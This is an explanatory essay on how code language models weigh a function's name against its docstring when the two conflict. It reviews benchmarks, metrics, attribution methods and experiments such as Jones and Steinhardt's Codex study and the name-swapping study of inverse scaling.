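# When a function's name and its documentation disagree: which one code language models follow

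## What a function's name and docstring each specify

A large language model writes code in response to a prompt, the text a programmer gives it. The prompt is often the opening of a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, and the model writes the rest. This opening usually indicates the wanted behaviour at least twice. The function's name hints at what it does, as in `sort_by_date`, and Python programmers often add a docstring, a natural-language description directly under the line that declares the function.

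A function's name and docstring usually agree, and when they do, it makes no difference which one the model relies on. They can conflict when a programmer copies a function and renames the copy without updating the docstring, or changes what the function should do and updates only one of the two. The model then has to follow one, combine them, or point out the conflict. A wrong choice is easy to miss because the code runs without an error either way.

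### The parts of a code prompt

Many studies of this question take their prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) reprints one of the problems, `largest_divisor`, with its parts labelled.

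The prompt opens with the signature, `def largest_divisor(n: int) -> int:`, which tells the model that the function takes one integer, `n`, and returns an integer. Going by the name alone, the function would just return `n`, since the largest divisor of 15 is 15. The docstring adds that the result must be smaller than `n` and gives an example in which `largest_divisor(15)` returns 5. The name and the docstring therefore specify slightly different functions, even though nobody created the conflict deliberately.

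The model is given nothing else. The problem also has a reference solution, which counts down from `n - 1` and returns the first number that divides `n`, and hidden tests, which check, for instance, that 3 gives 1 and 49 gives 7. The tests reflect the problem author's decision about what counts as correct, but that decision doesn't cover every input. When `n` is 1, the reference solution divides by zero, and the name, description and example don't specify what the function should do.

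Sometimes the signature clarifies an ambiguous name. The function in another HumanEval problem, reprinted in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), is named `sum_product`, which could easily mean a sum of several products. The declared return type, `Tuple[int, int]`, indicates two separate numbers, and the docstring confirms this. By contrast, Chen and colleagues show a problem whose function is named `solution`, which gives no hint of what the function does, so the docstring has to specify the whole task.

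These parts overlap, as Wu and Fard (2024) found in *HumanEvalComm* when they tried to make HumanEval problems ambiguous. The docstring of `incr_list` describes a list with its elements "incremented by 1". They changed this to "incremented by a number", but the example still showed `[1, 2, 3]` turning into `[2, 3, 4]`, which shows that the missing number is 1. Vague wording alone often didn't make a clarifying question necessary, so they also added some incorrect requirements.

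A docstring's description and examples can both specify what a function does, which complicates any test of names against docstrings. HumanEval prompts contain 2.7 examples on average, according to *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024). If a researcher changes only the function's name to a misleading one, the name conflicts with both the description and the examples. A model that ignores the name may then be copying the pattern in the examples and giving the description little weight.

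### One prompt, two programs

Jones and Steinhardt avoided that problem with a much barer prompt, in an experiment where they asked Codex for a function named `product_plus_2` that computes the sum of its inputs. In HumanEval's layout the request looks like this:

```python
def product_plus_2(x, y):
    """Return the sum of x and y."""
```

A model that follows the docstring writes

```python
def product_plus_2(x, y):
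    return x + y
```

and a model that follows the name writes

```python
def product_plus_2(x, y):
    return x * y + 2
```

For the inputs 3 and 4, the first program returns x + y = 7 and the second returns xy + 2 = 14. They agree only when x + y = xy + 2, which rearranges to (x − 1)(y − 1) = −1. The only whole numbers that satisfy this are 0 and 2, in either order, so almost any test will tell the two programs apart, but one that uses only that pair will miss the difference.

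### Why Python ignores the wording of both

Python does not check whether a function's docstring matches its name. The Python documentation's *Glossary* defines a docstring as text that comes first in a function, class or module, and that Python ignores when it runs the code. Python stores this text in the `__doc__` attribute, where help tools can find it. Changing the docstring of `product_plus_2` does not change what `product_plus_2(3, 4)` returns.

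The wording of the name has just as little effect. Python only requires the name in the definition to match the name in each call. If a programmer changes `product_plus_2` to `f` everywhere it occurs, the program runs exactly as before. (A program can inspect its own names and docstrings and act on them, but ordinary functions don't.) The name still matters for testing. HumanEval stores it in a field named `entry_point`, which identifies the function for the tests, so a model can't resolve the conflict by renaming the function `add`.

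Only convention keeps a function's name, docstring and code in agreement. The rules in *PEP 0257*, Python's style guide for docstrings, are "conventions, not laws or syntax". Under Doc-SIG's June 2001 version, programmers word a one-line docstring as a command ("Return that"), not as a description. "Return the sum of x and y" can therefore be an instruction to write new code or a description of existing code, and only the context shows which.

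### What can settle a conflict

When a function's name conflicts with its description and no code exists yet, as with `product_plus_2`, the correct program depends only on what the programmer intended. The programmer may have wanted a sum and kept a name from an earlier plan, or wanted the product plus two and pasted in the wrong docstring. A full sentence is probably harder to get wrong by accident than a name, but that is an assumption about how people make mistakes. Researchers avoid the problem by stipulating which program is correct. Jones and Steinhardt choose the sum, so "accuracy" in their experiment means agreement with the description. They point out that the errors would still be systematic if the labels "correct" and "incorrect" were swapped.

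A name can also conflict with code that someone has already written:

```python
def product_plus_2(x, y):
    return x + y
```

Here, running the function on 3 and 4 returns 7, so a model that answers 14 is wrong about the output, whatever the programmer intended. But running the code doesn't show whether the programmer chose a bad name or wrote a bad body, so a model asked to repair the function has to guess what the programmer intended.

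A docstring can also conflict with existing code, and either one may be wrong. Suppose the body is `return x * y + 2` and the docstring reads "Return the sum of x and y." The function returns 14 for 3 and 4, so the docstring doesn't describe what the code does. The docstring may have been correct until somebody changed the code without updating it. Or it may be the only remaining record of what the function was supposed to do, in which case the body has the bug.

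### The tasks

In *generation*, the model receives a signature and a description and writes the whole body, so the conflict is between name and description. In *completion*, the prompt also contains the start of the body, which gives the model another cue. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) built such prompts by adding the first half of the lines of each reference solution.

The remaining tasks usually start from finished code. In *output prediction*, the model reads a function and an input and gives the result. Austin, Odena and colleagues (*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, 2021) found that even their best models generally couldn't do this, so a wrong answer from a model of that generation is poor evidence that the function's name caused the error. In *summarisation*, the model reads code and describes it. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write docstrings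 and graded the results by hand. One of its most common failures was to rely too heavily on the function's name and invent a problem unrelated to the body.

In *test writing*, the model produces inputs for checking a program, often with the expected results. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) studies this task using 118,611 wrong human solutions to 500 contest problems. In the running example, a model that writes `assert product_plus_2(3, 4) == 7` has followed the docstring, and one that writes 14 instead of 7 has followed the name.

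### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@1

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already contained solutions to many public programming problems. But OpenAI warns in its description of the dataset that later training data will probably include HumanEval, and Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, cite estimates that 8 to 18% of it overlaps with training sets. A model that has memorised `largest_divisor` might reproduce the solution from the name alone or from the docstring alone, so its answer is weak evidence about how it weighs the two.

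Austin and colleagues created the other standard benchmark, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which contains 974 tasks written by crowd workers. Its original prompts have neither a signature nor a docstring. Each gives a description, typically one sentence, and then three tests such as `assert check(70) == False`. The function's name appears only in the tests, which also show what the function should return, so this format is poorly suited to testing the effect of a misleading name. Wang and colleagues recast the tasks in HumanEval's layout. The descriptions also needed editing. Austin and colleagues checked and edited a subset by hand, and on 100 problems that exist in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%.

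Studies that use these benchmarks mostly report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c answers that pass, and averaging over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

With k = 1, the bracket reduces to c/n, the share of answers that pass. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, a version the UK government publishes, draws five by default. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a single answer from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Pass@1 is then the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt. The largest Codex model in 2021 had a pass@1 of 28.8%.

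Pass@k with larger values of k is a bad fit for studying conflicts because it can hide them. Suppose a model answers the `product_plus_2` prompt ten times, five times with the sum and five times with the product plus two. Its pass@1 on that prompt is 0.5, but its pass@10 is 1.

Code can pass the tests and still be wrong. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* reports 19 wrong solutions that passed all of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the problems and adds many more tests (roughly 764 per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*). These caught a lot of wrong code that the original tests had missed.

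### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model solves every prompt in a set of simple sums, a researcher adds conflicting names, and pass@1 drops to 5%. It's tempting to conclude that the model follows names. The score doesn't show that. OpenAI's *human eval*, the official test program, records each answer only as passed, timed out or failed, and quite different answers end up under "failed":

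| What the model writes | Result for 3 and 4 | Tests for the sum | Cue the answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return x + y` | 7 | pass | docstring |
| `return x * y + 2` | 14 | fail | name |
| `return x + y + 2` | 9 | fail | a mixture of both |
| `return x * y` | 12 | fail | part of the name |
| code that doesn't run | none | fail | neither |

If most failures look like the second row, the model followed the name, but if most look like the last row, the odd prompt merely confused it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a follow rate, the share of outputs that implement what a given cue specifies, whether or not that cue is the right one. When the tests encode the docstring, pass@1 approximates the follow rate for the docstring, but the researcher has to count separately how many outputs follow the name. Jones and Steinhardt first measure how far accuracy falls, then check how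 many of the answers match the function's name.

A stable score can also mislead. Akli and colleagues altered the wording of programming problems and counted how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of longer contest problems, the two counts were almost equal, so pass@1 hardly moved although many answers had changed.

To measure how often a model follows a function's name, a researcher needs a name that specifies something a program can do, such as `product_plus_2` but not `solution`. The researcher also needs a comparison without the conflicting name, since the model might still give the answer that matches it.

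Neither measure has an obvious way to score a model that notices the conflict. The default instruction in Inspect Evals includes the line "Your response should only contain the code for this function", so a model that follows it can't ask whether the author meant the name or the docstring. Wu and Fard let the model choose between writing code and asking a question, and counted the questions.

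## Why training could favour the name or the docstring

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next piece of text. In code, a function's name and docstring both help to predict the body that follows, even though their wording doesn't affect how Python runs it. So whether a model writes a sum or a product for `product_plus_2` should depend partly on whether names or docstrings predicted function bodies better in the code it learned from.

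### Names as evidence of behaviour

The usual reason to expect names to be a good guide is the naturalness hypothesis. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), the hypothesis is that software is a form of human communication, so large collections of code have statistical patterns much like those of ordinary language, and programming tools can exploit them. Hindle and colleagues found the first evidence in 2012 using n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. Code was even more predictable than English, as *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) recounts.

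*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) reports a gap in perplexity of about 8 to 16 times between English and code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces at each step. Code became more repetitive when the researchers removed the syntactic markers, which suggests that the gap comes from programmers choosing to write in familiar ways rather than just from the rigid grammar of programming languages. English that takes more effort to read and write, such as legal texts and NASA directives, fell between ordinary English and code.

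If programmers write to be understood, a function named `sort_by_date` will nearly always sort by date. This is an inference, because these studies measured how predictable code is, not how well names predict behaviour. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) give more direct evidence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They replaced the identifiers in functions with placeholders such as `VAR_0` and had a model predict each function's name. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 13.26% for Java and 30.18% for Python.

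Training could also favour names because they are always present. In the *ReCUBE* (2026) benchmark, 54.4% of functions have no docstring. If training data is similar, a model must often predict a function's body from little besides its signature.

### Weighing the two cues as odds

Suppose the model has only two programs to choose from, the product plus two ("product" for short) and the sum. If the name and the docstring are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

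$$\frac{P(\text{product}\mid\text{name, docstring})}{P(\text{sum}\mid\text{name, docstring})}=\frac{P(\text{product})}{P(\text{sum})}\times\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{product})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{sum})}\times\frac{P(\text{docstring}\mid\text{product})}{P(\text{docstring}\mid\text{sum})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is how common the two programs are relative to each other, ignoring the name and docstring. The other two are likelihood ratios. The name's ratio compares how often programmers name a function `product_plus_2` when it returns the product plus two with how often they do so when it returns the sum.

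Here is an example with invented numbers. Say the two programs are equally common, the name favours the product 1,000 to 1, and the docstring favours the sum 100 to 1. The odds are 1 × 1,000 × 1/100 = 10, so the name wins 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. The docstring could have the weaker ratio if outdated docstrings are more common than outdated names, but it takes only a modest change in the numbers to reverse the result:

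| Invented change to the example | Prior odds (product : sum) | Name favours product | Docstring favours sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | product, 10 to 1 |
| a vaguer name, such as `combine_2` | 1 : 1 | 5 to 1 | 100 to 1 | sum, 20 to 1 |
| a docstring that also shows 3 and 4 giving 7 | 1 : 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | sum, 10 to 1 |
| sums are much more common in code | 1 : 50 | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | sum, 5 to 1 |

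A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training rewards it for predictions close to the true odds. Here, both programs begin with `return x` and differ only in the next symbol, which is either `*` or `+`. At odds of 10 to 1 for the product, a model that samples its answers would write the product about 91% of the time. With greedy decoding it would write the product every time, so a fairly mild preference can produce a follow rate of 100%.

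### Docstrings that repeat the name

The formula multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which is only valid if the name and the docstring are independent given the function's behaviour. They usually aren't, because the same person writes both and reuses the words. Assuming independence would be reasonable if one programmer named the function and another described it without seeing the name.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, measured how much docstrings overlap with code in Python functions from public GitHub repositories. For each function, they calculated the percentage of the docstring's tokens (the pieces of words a model reads) that also appear in the code. They plot the spread of these percentages but don't give an average. The percentages depend on how a model splits words, and for the same human-written docstrings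 they are much higher with the tokenizer of CodeT5, a small model for code, than with Llama 2's. Much of the overlap comes from the functions' names, which the docstrings often closely resemble.

They then asked models to write the docstrings themselves, and changed the code to see what the models relied on. The scores below are BLEU-4, which measures how closely the wording matches the human docstring, from 0 to 100:

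| What the model sees | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original function | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.41 |
| name scrambled into nonsense | 11.59 | 18.72 | 21.25 |
| name taken from another function | 11.34 | 15.69 | 21.23 |
| signature only, no body | 13.94 | 11.90 | 18.16 |

Given only the signature, Llama 2 70B kept about 81% of its score, and CodeT5 did better than it did with a whole function whose name was scrambled. These results show how much of a typical docstring a reader could guess from the signature. They don't show that the models understood the functions from their names, because BLEU rewards shared words and the human docstrings share many words with the names. The wrong names clearly misled PaLM 2, but Llama 2 70B scored almost the same with a wrong name as with a scrambled one, although Haldar and Hockenmaier show individual cases where the wrong name misled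 it.

The overlap breaks the independence assumption because a docstring that rewords the name adds little new evidence. Multiplying the two ratios when the name and docstring agree therefore counts the same evidence twice. If they disagree, the correct odds depend on how that particular disagreement tends to come about, and the separate ratios may not matter much. Suppose a model's training data contains 40 functions named `product_plus_2` whose docstrings describe a sum (invented numbers again). If 30 return the product plus two, because somebody rewrote the code and forgot to update the docstring, and 10 return the sum, the correct odds are 3 to 1 for the name, whatever the separate ratios are.

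A model has probably seen few or no functions with any given mismatch between name and docstring. It has to extrapolate from functions where the two agree, and it can predict those correctly without a settled rule about which one to trust.

### Subtracting the misleading part of a name

Names are useful on the whole but sometimes misleading, and Gao and colleagues tried to remove the misleading part while keeping the useful part. In one of their examples, a model correctly named a function "sort". When they renamed the variable `arr` to `f`, which doesn't change what the function does, the model's answer became "open". Their explanation is that `f` often stands for a file in Java functions named `open`, so the model had learned to associate the letter with that name.

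They divide the influence of identifiers into two causal effects. In the indirect effect, the model combines the identifiers with the rest of the code and bases its prediction on both. In the direct effect, identifiers influence the prediction on their own, as `f` did. The direct effect is the misleading one. (One sentence of their introduction has the labels the other way round, but their causal diagram and their formula both treat the direct effect as the part to remove.)

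Their method, CREAM, has the same network score three versions of the input: the code without its identifiers ($Z_f$), the complete code ($Z_k$), and the identifiers alone ($Z_t$). During most of the training, the prediction is the average of the three scores. When the trained model is used, CREAM estimates what it would answer if it saw only the identifiers, and subtracts a share α of that answer. This step is the counterfactual inference. Leaving out constants, the final score is

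$$Z' = Z_f + Z_k + (1-\alpha)\,Z_t$$

Setting α to 0 subtracts nothing, and setting it to 1 removes the identifiers-only score. The researchers used values from 0.4 to 0.8. Because these scores are logarithmic, adding them multiplies the odds. If the name's 1,000 to 1 in the invented example came entirely through the direct effect, α = 0.6 would reduce it to 1,000^0.4, or about 16 to 1, and the overall odds would favour the docstring by roughly 6 to 1.

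To test CREAM, Gao and colleagues randomly replaced identifiers with others from the same dataset. CodeBERT, a small model trained on code and text, had an average F1 of 40.81 at naming functions in the original code and 17.91 in the altered code. With CREAM, it scored 40.49 on the original code and 26.08 on the altered code. CREAM also raised CodeBERT's accuracy at detecting defects in the altered code from 57.24% to 62.01%.

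The subtraction accounts for only part of the improvement. On PHP functions, CodeBERT's F1 after the swap rose from 23.43 to 31.26 with the three-part training alone, and to 35.80 when the subtraction was added. Increasing α, the strength of the subtraction, always improved performance on swapped code, but on the original code performance peaked at around 0.6 and then fell. So even the shortcut from identifier to answer helps on ordinary code, as one would expect from the naturalness hypothesis. None of the three tasks involved writing code from a docstring, though, so it's unclear whether subtracting the name's direct effect would help a model follow a description.

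### Measuring the weight of each cue

The odds model would be much easier to test if researchers could directly measure how much weight a model gives the name and the docstring. One possible measure is attention, the set of numbers that determine how much each token in a transformer draws on every other token. *LEANCODE* (2025) reports that CodeBERT gives high attention to tokens in method signatures, function calls and return statements. This finding applies to searching and summarising code, not writing it.

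*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the words that two programmers marked as important in 1,138 code-generation task descriptions with the words that six models, including GPT-4, relied on. The programmers marked about 7 out of 30 words in each description. Their words consistently differed from the models', and attention patterns could explain 27% of the errors in 211 wrong programs. These results are relevant to how well models read a description, but not to how they weigh it against a name.

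*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) found that models increasingly overlook the prompt as they generate more code, and that strengthening the influence of chosen prompt tokens improved the results. *CodeTD* (2026) found stronger attention links between prompt and output in correct code than in hallucinated code. Both findings suggest that a model has more opportunity to drift from the docstring when it writes a long function. But the name is also part of the prompt, so neither finding indicates whether the model would follow the name or the docstring.

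Attention may also be a poor measure of influence. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that attention doesn't accurately represent a model's internal logic. Its own method starts from an empty context and adds one prompt token at a time, always the one that most raises the probability of the model's next token, until a small set is enough to preserve the prediction. For a 110-million-parameter model completing functions without docstrings, these sets contained identifiers about 20 times as often as comments. This is weak evidence that names have more influence, because code contains far more identifiers than comments, and the median probability attached to each was almost the same (0.065 for identifiers and 0.062 for comments). The identifiers also include variables, so there is no separate figure for the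 function's own name.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses larger units, such as a summary sentence or the function signature, which suit this question better. Its tool, FeatureSHAP, removes different combinations of these parts and measures how similar the new output is to the original. It then gives each part a Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In one example, two parts of the prompt account for about 78% of the total. The researchers mainly tested whether developers find the tool useful and whether it gives low scores to irrelevant sentences, which it does.

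Even a perfect Shapley value would say little about conflicts if the prompt contained none. Take a prompt with two parts, a name and a docstring, and write v for the similarity to the original output:

$$\phi_{\text{name}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{name})-v(\text{nothing})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{docstring})\big]$$

If either part alone produces the same program, and an empty prompt produces a completely different one, the name's credit is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and the docstring's is also ½. The tool would divide the credit equally even if the model followed the name every time the two disagreed.

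In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which, for example, "even" becomes "odd" in a name or comment while the code stays the same. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict the output. Accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when the name or comment conflicted with the code, and up to 49% of the answers matched the misleading name or comment. These figures overstate how often models are misled in general, because the researchers kept only pairs that caused a conflict in at least one of the models.

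To trace the cause, they used activation patching. They ran a model on both versions of a function, copied its internal state at one token and one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer moved towards that of the first run. Copying the state at the changed word in the early layers moved the answer essentially all the way, which is close to guaranteed because that word is the only difference between the two prompts. More informatively, a few other tokens (typically just one) carried about half of the effect in the middle layers. In one case, a wrong "odd" influenced the answer through the `0` in the code's test for even numbers. The changed word seems to affect how the model represents the code itself, well before it writes an answer.

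This comes closest to measuring a cue's influence causally, but it comes from reading finished code and tests one location at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that such tests can miss interactions. In 171 of 185 runs on three other models, the predicted interaction between two locations was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both together. The combined effect of a name and a docstring is an interaction of this kind.

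### What to expect in a conflict

Under the odds model, which cue wins depends on the particular name and docstring. A specific, familiar name should have more influence than a vague one, and added detail or examples should strengthen the docstring. With an opaque name such as `f`, the language model should rely almost entirely on the docstring. A very common name could have extra influence if it triggers recall of a memorised function. Later training could also change the balance, for instance when developers train a model to rank instructions above the output of tools. Because nobody knows the actual ratios, the odds model can be made to fit almost any single result after the fact. Testing it requires comparisons in which a researcher changes one cue and keeps everything else the same.

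Even a model that estimates probabilities perfectly could write the wrong program. Favouring likely code is usually sensible. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten projects and found that language models assign significantly lower probability to buggy code. But these probabilities describe what programmers in general wrote after similar prompts, and a user wants one particular function. If ten out of eleven programmers who wrote the `product_plus_2` prompt wanted the product plus two, a model with exactly those probabilities would give the eleventh the wrong function every time under greedy decoding.

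## Experiments that set a name against the stated behaviour

To test the odds model, researchers can give a language model a description it can implement, add a name that contradicts the description, and see which one it follows. Jones and Steinhardt did this with Codex in 2022, and Codex followed the name far more often than the description. Their experiment is still the most direct evidence. Later researchers have mostly studied a related conflict, in which the prompt gives a familiar name a different meaning from the one the model learned.

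### Codex and the contradictory names

People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one instead, which psychologists call attribute substitution. For example, a professor asked how likely a job candidate is to get tenure may instead judge how impressive the candidate's talk was. This led Jones and Steinhardt to suspect that Codex took a similar shortcut and worked out the wanted behaviour from the function's name.

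They started from requests that Codex already answered correctly, for functions that return the sum, the difference or the product of their inputs. Then they added names such as `product_plus_2`, which combine one of these operations with one of ten numbers (0 to 5, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000). This gave 90 prompts. They also varied where the name stood:

```text
Name inside the request:
    Write a function that computes the sum of its inputs called product_plus_2

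Name below the description:
    Write a function that computes the sum of its inputs
    """
    def product_plus_2

Name above the description:
    def product_plus_2(x, y):
        #returns the sum of its inputs
```

Codex answered with greedy decoding, so each prompt produced one program. Jones and Steinhardt checked whether that program did what the description specified, what the name specified, or neither:

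| Where the name stood | Correct (follows the description) | Matches the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no conflicting name | 100.0% | – | 0.0% |
| inside the request | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
| below the description | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The first row is 100% by construction because the experiment used only requests that Codex could answer. Once a conflicting name was present, Codex followed the description only about 4% of the time in all three placements of the name. How often it followed the name varied far more between placements, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

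The conflicts varied in strength. Three descriptions, three operations in the name and ten numbers make exactly 90 combinations, so about a third of the prompts apparently paired a description with a name that used the same operation, such as a sum called `sum_plus_2`. Three of these had no real conflict, because `sum_plus_0` is just the sum. The 4.4% correct in each of the first two placements is four answers out of 90. If three of those four came from the prompts without a conflict, Codex followed the description in only one of 87 real conflicts. The percentages in the last row don't fit 90 prompts but fit 87 (4 correct, 45 matching the name and 38 other errors), perhaps because Jones and Steinhardt left out the three prompts without a conflict.

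### Does Codex "follow the name"?

The names clearly changed what Codex wrote. It could write a correct sum when the request had no conflicting name, and it's hard to see why else it would multiply the inputs and add two. The product plus two is slightly more complicated than the sum, so Codex wasn't falling back on an easier program. If it took a shortcut, it was in which part of the prompt it used.

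It's much less clear that this was a mistake. In the first placement, the user asks for a function "called" `product_plus_2`, so the name is part of the request. A human programmer might well suspect that the user had written "sum" by accident. Jones and Steinhardt count only the sum as correct, but 80% of the answers would have satisfied a user who wanted the product plus two.

The prompt with the name above the description doesn't have this problem and is the closest to how Python programmers write functions, but it gives the weakest evidence that Codex follows the name. Just over half of the answers match the name, and nearly as many match neither cue. Jones and Steinhardt don't break down these other errors. Some might be mixtures such as `x + y + 2`, which takes the operation from the description and the number from the name, and some might be nonsense. The safest reading of this row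 is that the conflicting name almost always stopped Codex from following the description, and that Codex did what the name specified about half the time.

Position alone may not explain the differences between the rows, because the prompts differed in other ways too. The version with the name on top also replaced the command ("Write a function") with a comment and supplied the parameters `x` and `y`. The follow rate for the name did fall when the description came last, as it would if whatever comes last had the most influence, but accuracy didn't rise.

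The design also favoured the name. `product_plus_2` specifies an exact calculation, and hardly anyone would choose it for a function that does something else. The descriptions were a few words long and, unlike HumanEval's docstrings, had no examples. In the odds model, Jones and Steinhardt tested a name with an unusually high likelihood ratio against a description with an ordinary one. They didn't try the reverse, such as a function named `add` with a detailed docstring about multiplying the inputs and adding two. All 90 prompts are variations on three descriptions, so they provide less independent evidence than 90 different tasks would.

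All of these answers came from one model. Jones and Steinhardt also had access to CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce with about 6 billion parameters, but they left it out because it often produced nonsense for prompts like these.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that Codex was bad at following a docstring even when the name agreed with it. Each prompt was an ordinary HumanEval problem preceded by an unrelated function with a useless body, such as `pass`, the Python command that does nothing. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 3.0%, and 92.7% of its answers contained the `pass` line, up from 9.7%. When the useless body was `return False`, Codex copied that line in 65.6% of its answers, even for functions whose signatures declared a different return type. CodeGen did about as badly. If a `pass` from an unrelated function can override a name, a description and several examples,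 Codex may have followed the name `product_plus_2` over the docstring more because it follows descriptions unreliably than because it gives names special weight.

Jones and Steinhardt also put a flawed version of the requested function in front of the prompt, and both models copied lines from it. The results hardly changed when the two functions had different names, made by adding a 1 to one and a 2 to the other, so the copying didn't depend much on the shared name. For instance, when the prompt included none of the correct solution, Codex's accuracy was 34.1% with the shared name and 30.0% with different names.

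To explain the main result, Jones and Steinhardt suggest that on GitHub "programs may more often match their function signature than docstring". If so, Codex was accurately predicting what a function called `product_plus_2` contains. They didn't count how often programs on GitHub match each one, so this remains a guess.

### Names that fit two behaviours

Some names don't contradict the description but fail to rule out a different program. A function that squares the sum of its inputs and one that sums their squares could both be called `square_sum`. They compute different things:

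$$(x+y)^2 = x^2 + y^2 + 2xy$$

The square of the sum, (x + y)², differs from the sum of the squares, x² + y², by 2xy, so the two are equal only if x or y is zero. For 3 and 4, the square of the sum is 49 and the sum of the squares is 25.

Jones and Steinhardt combined three operations on two numbers (sum, difference and product) with four operations on one number (square, cube, quadruple and square root) into twelve pairs. Codex solved 50% when asked to apply the one-number operation first, as in summing the squares, and 17% when they reversed the order. Of the errors caused by reversing the order, 75% were solutions to the more common order. In one case, Codex correctly named its function `square_sum` for a request to square the sum, but then squared the inputs before adding them.

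They suggest that programmers usually apply the one-number operation first, for example when they calculate distances or variances, so Codex saw that order more often in training. In the odds model, this would be an effect of the prior odds. The name favours neither program by much, so Codex writes the more common one despite the description. Again, they didn't check the frequencies on GitHub.

With only twelve pairs, 50% and 17% are six and two correct answers. The effect was weaker when the prompt gave the correct name with the description underneath as a comment. Accuracy was then 54.1%, which fits 13 correct answers out of 24 if both orders are counted. Only 27.2% of the errors (three out of eleven, on the same assumption) came from switching to the more common order, but none came from switching to the less common one, so the bias was still present.

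An ambiguous name matters more when the function does something irreversible. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for code that deletes every file that imports *all* of several named packages. With one or two packages, Codex was right on 90% of prompts. With three or more, on at least 80% of prompts it wrote code that deletes the wrong files, typically any file that imports even one of the packages. They got similar results when they put the description under the signature `delete_all_with_libraries(directory)`, although more of the errors were harmless. That name fits both the right program and the dangerous one, so only the description distinguishes them, and Codex followed it less often as the list of packages got longer.

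### When the prompt redefines a familiar name

A name like `product_plus_2` gets its meaning from the English words in it. Other names have a fixed meaning that a model has seen in millions of programs. In Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. But Python lets a programmer reassign these names, and that creates a conflict that can be settled by running the code:

```python
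len, print = print, len

def show_length(items):
    """Print how many items there are."""
```

The first line swaps `len` and `print`, so `print` now returns the length of a list and `len` displays it. The correct body is therefore `len(print(items))`. The usual body, `print(len(items))`, displays the whole list and then crashes. The docstring is accurate, but a model has to override its own knowledge of what the names usually mean.

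Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 problems from real code. They took functions with docstrings from 559 GitHub repositories, chose two built-in functions that each one used, and added a line before the function that swaps their names. Each problem had two possible bodies: the original, which the swap makes wrong, and a corrected one with the two names exchanged throughout. They then measured which body each model assigned the higher probability after the prompt.

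Every model preferred the wrong body on every problem, so accuracy was zero and couldn't distinguish between models of different sizes. The models were compared by loss instead, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the correct body relative to the wrong one. The table shows the correlation between model size and loss, both on logarithmic scales. A positive number means that larger models did worse.

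| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation of size with loss |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 0.125 to 13 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 0.35 to 175 | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 0.35 to 175 | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, trained on several languages | 0.35 to 16 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, trained further on Python | 0.35 to 16 | 0.10 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 12 and 175 | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 0.08 to 11 | 0.01 |

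In the families trained mainly on ordinary text, larger models were more confident in the wrong answer. This is called inverse scaling, because larger models usually do better. Among the models trained on code, size made little clear difference. Codex seems to be the exception, but it had only two models, and any two points on a line correlate perfectly. The correlations for the other families are also rough, because each had only four to six sizes.

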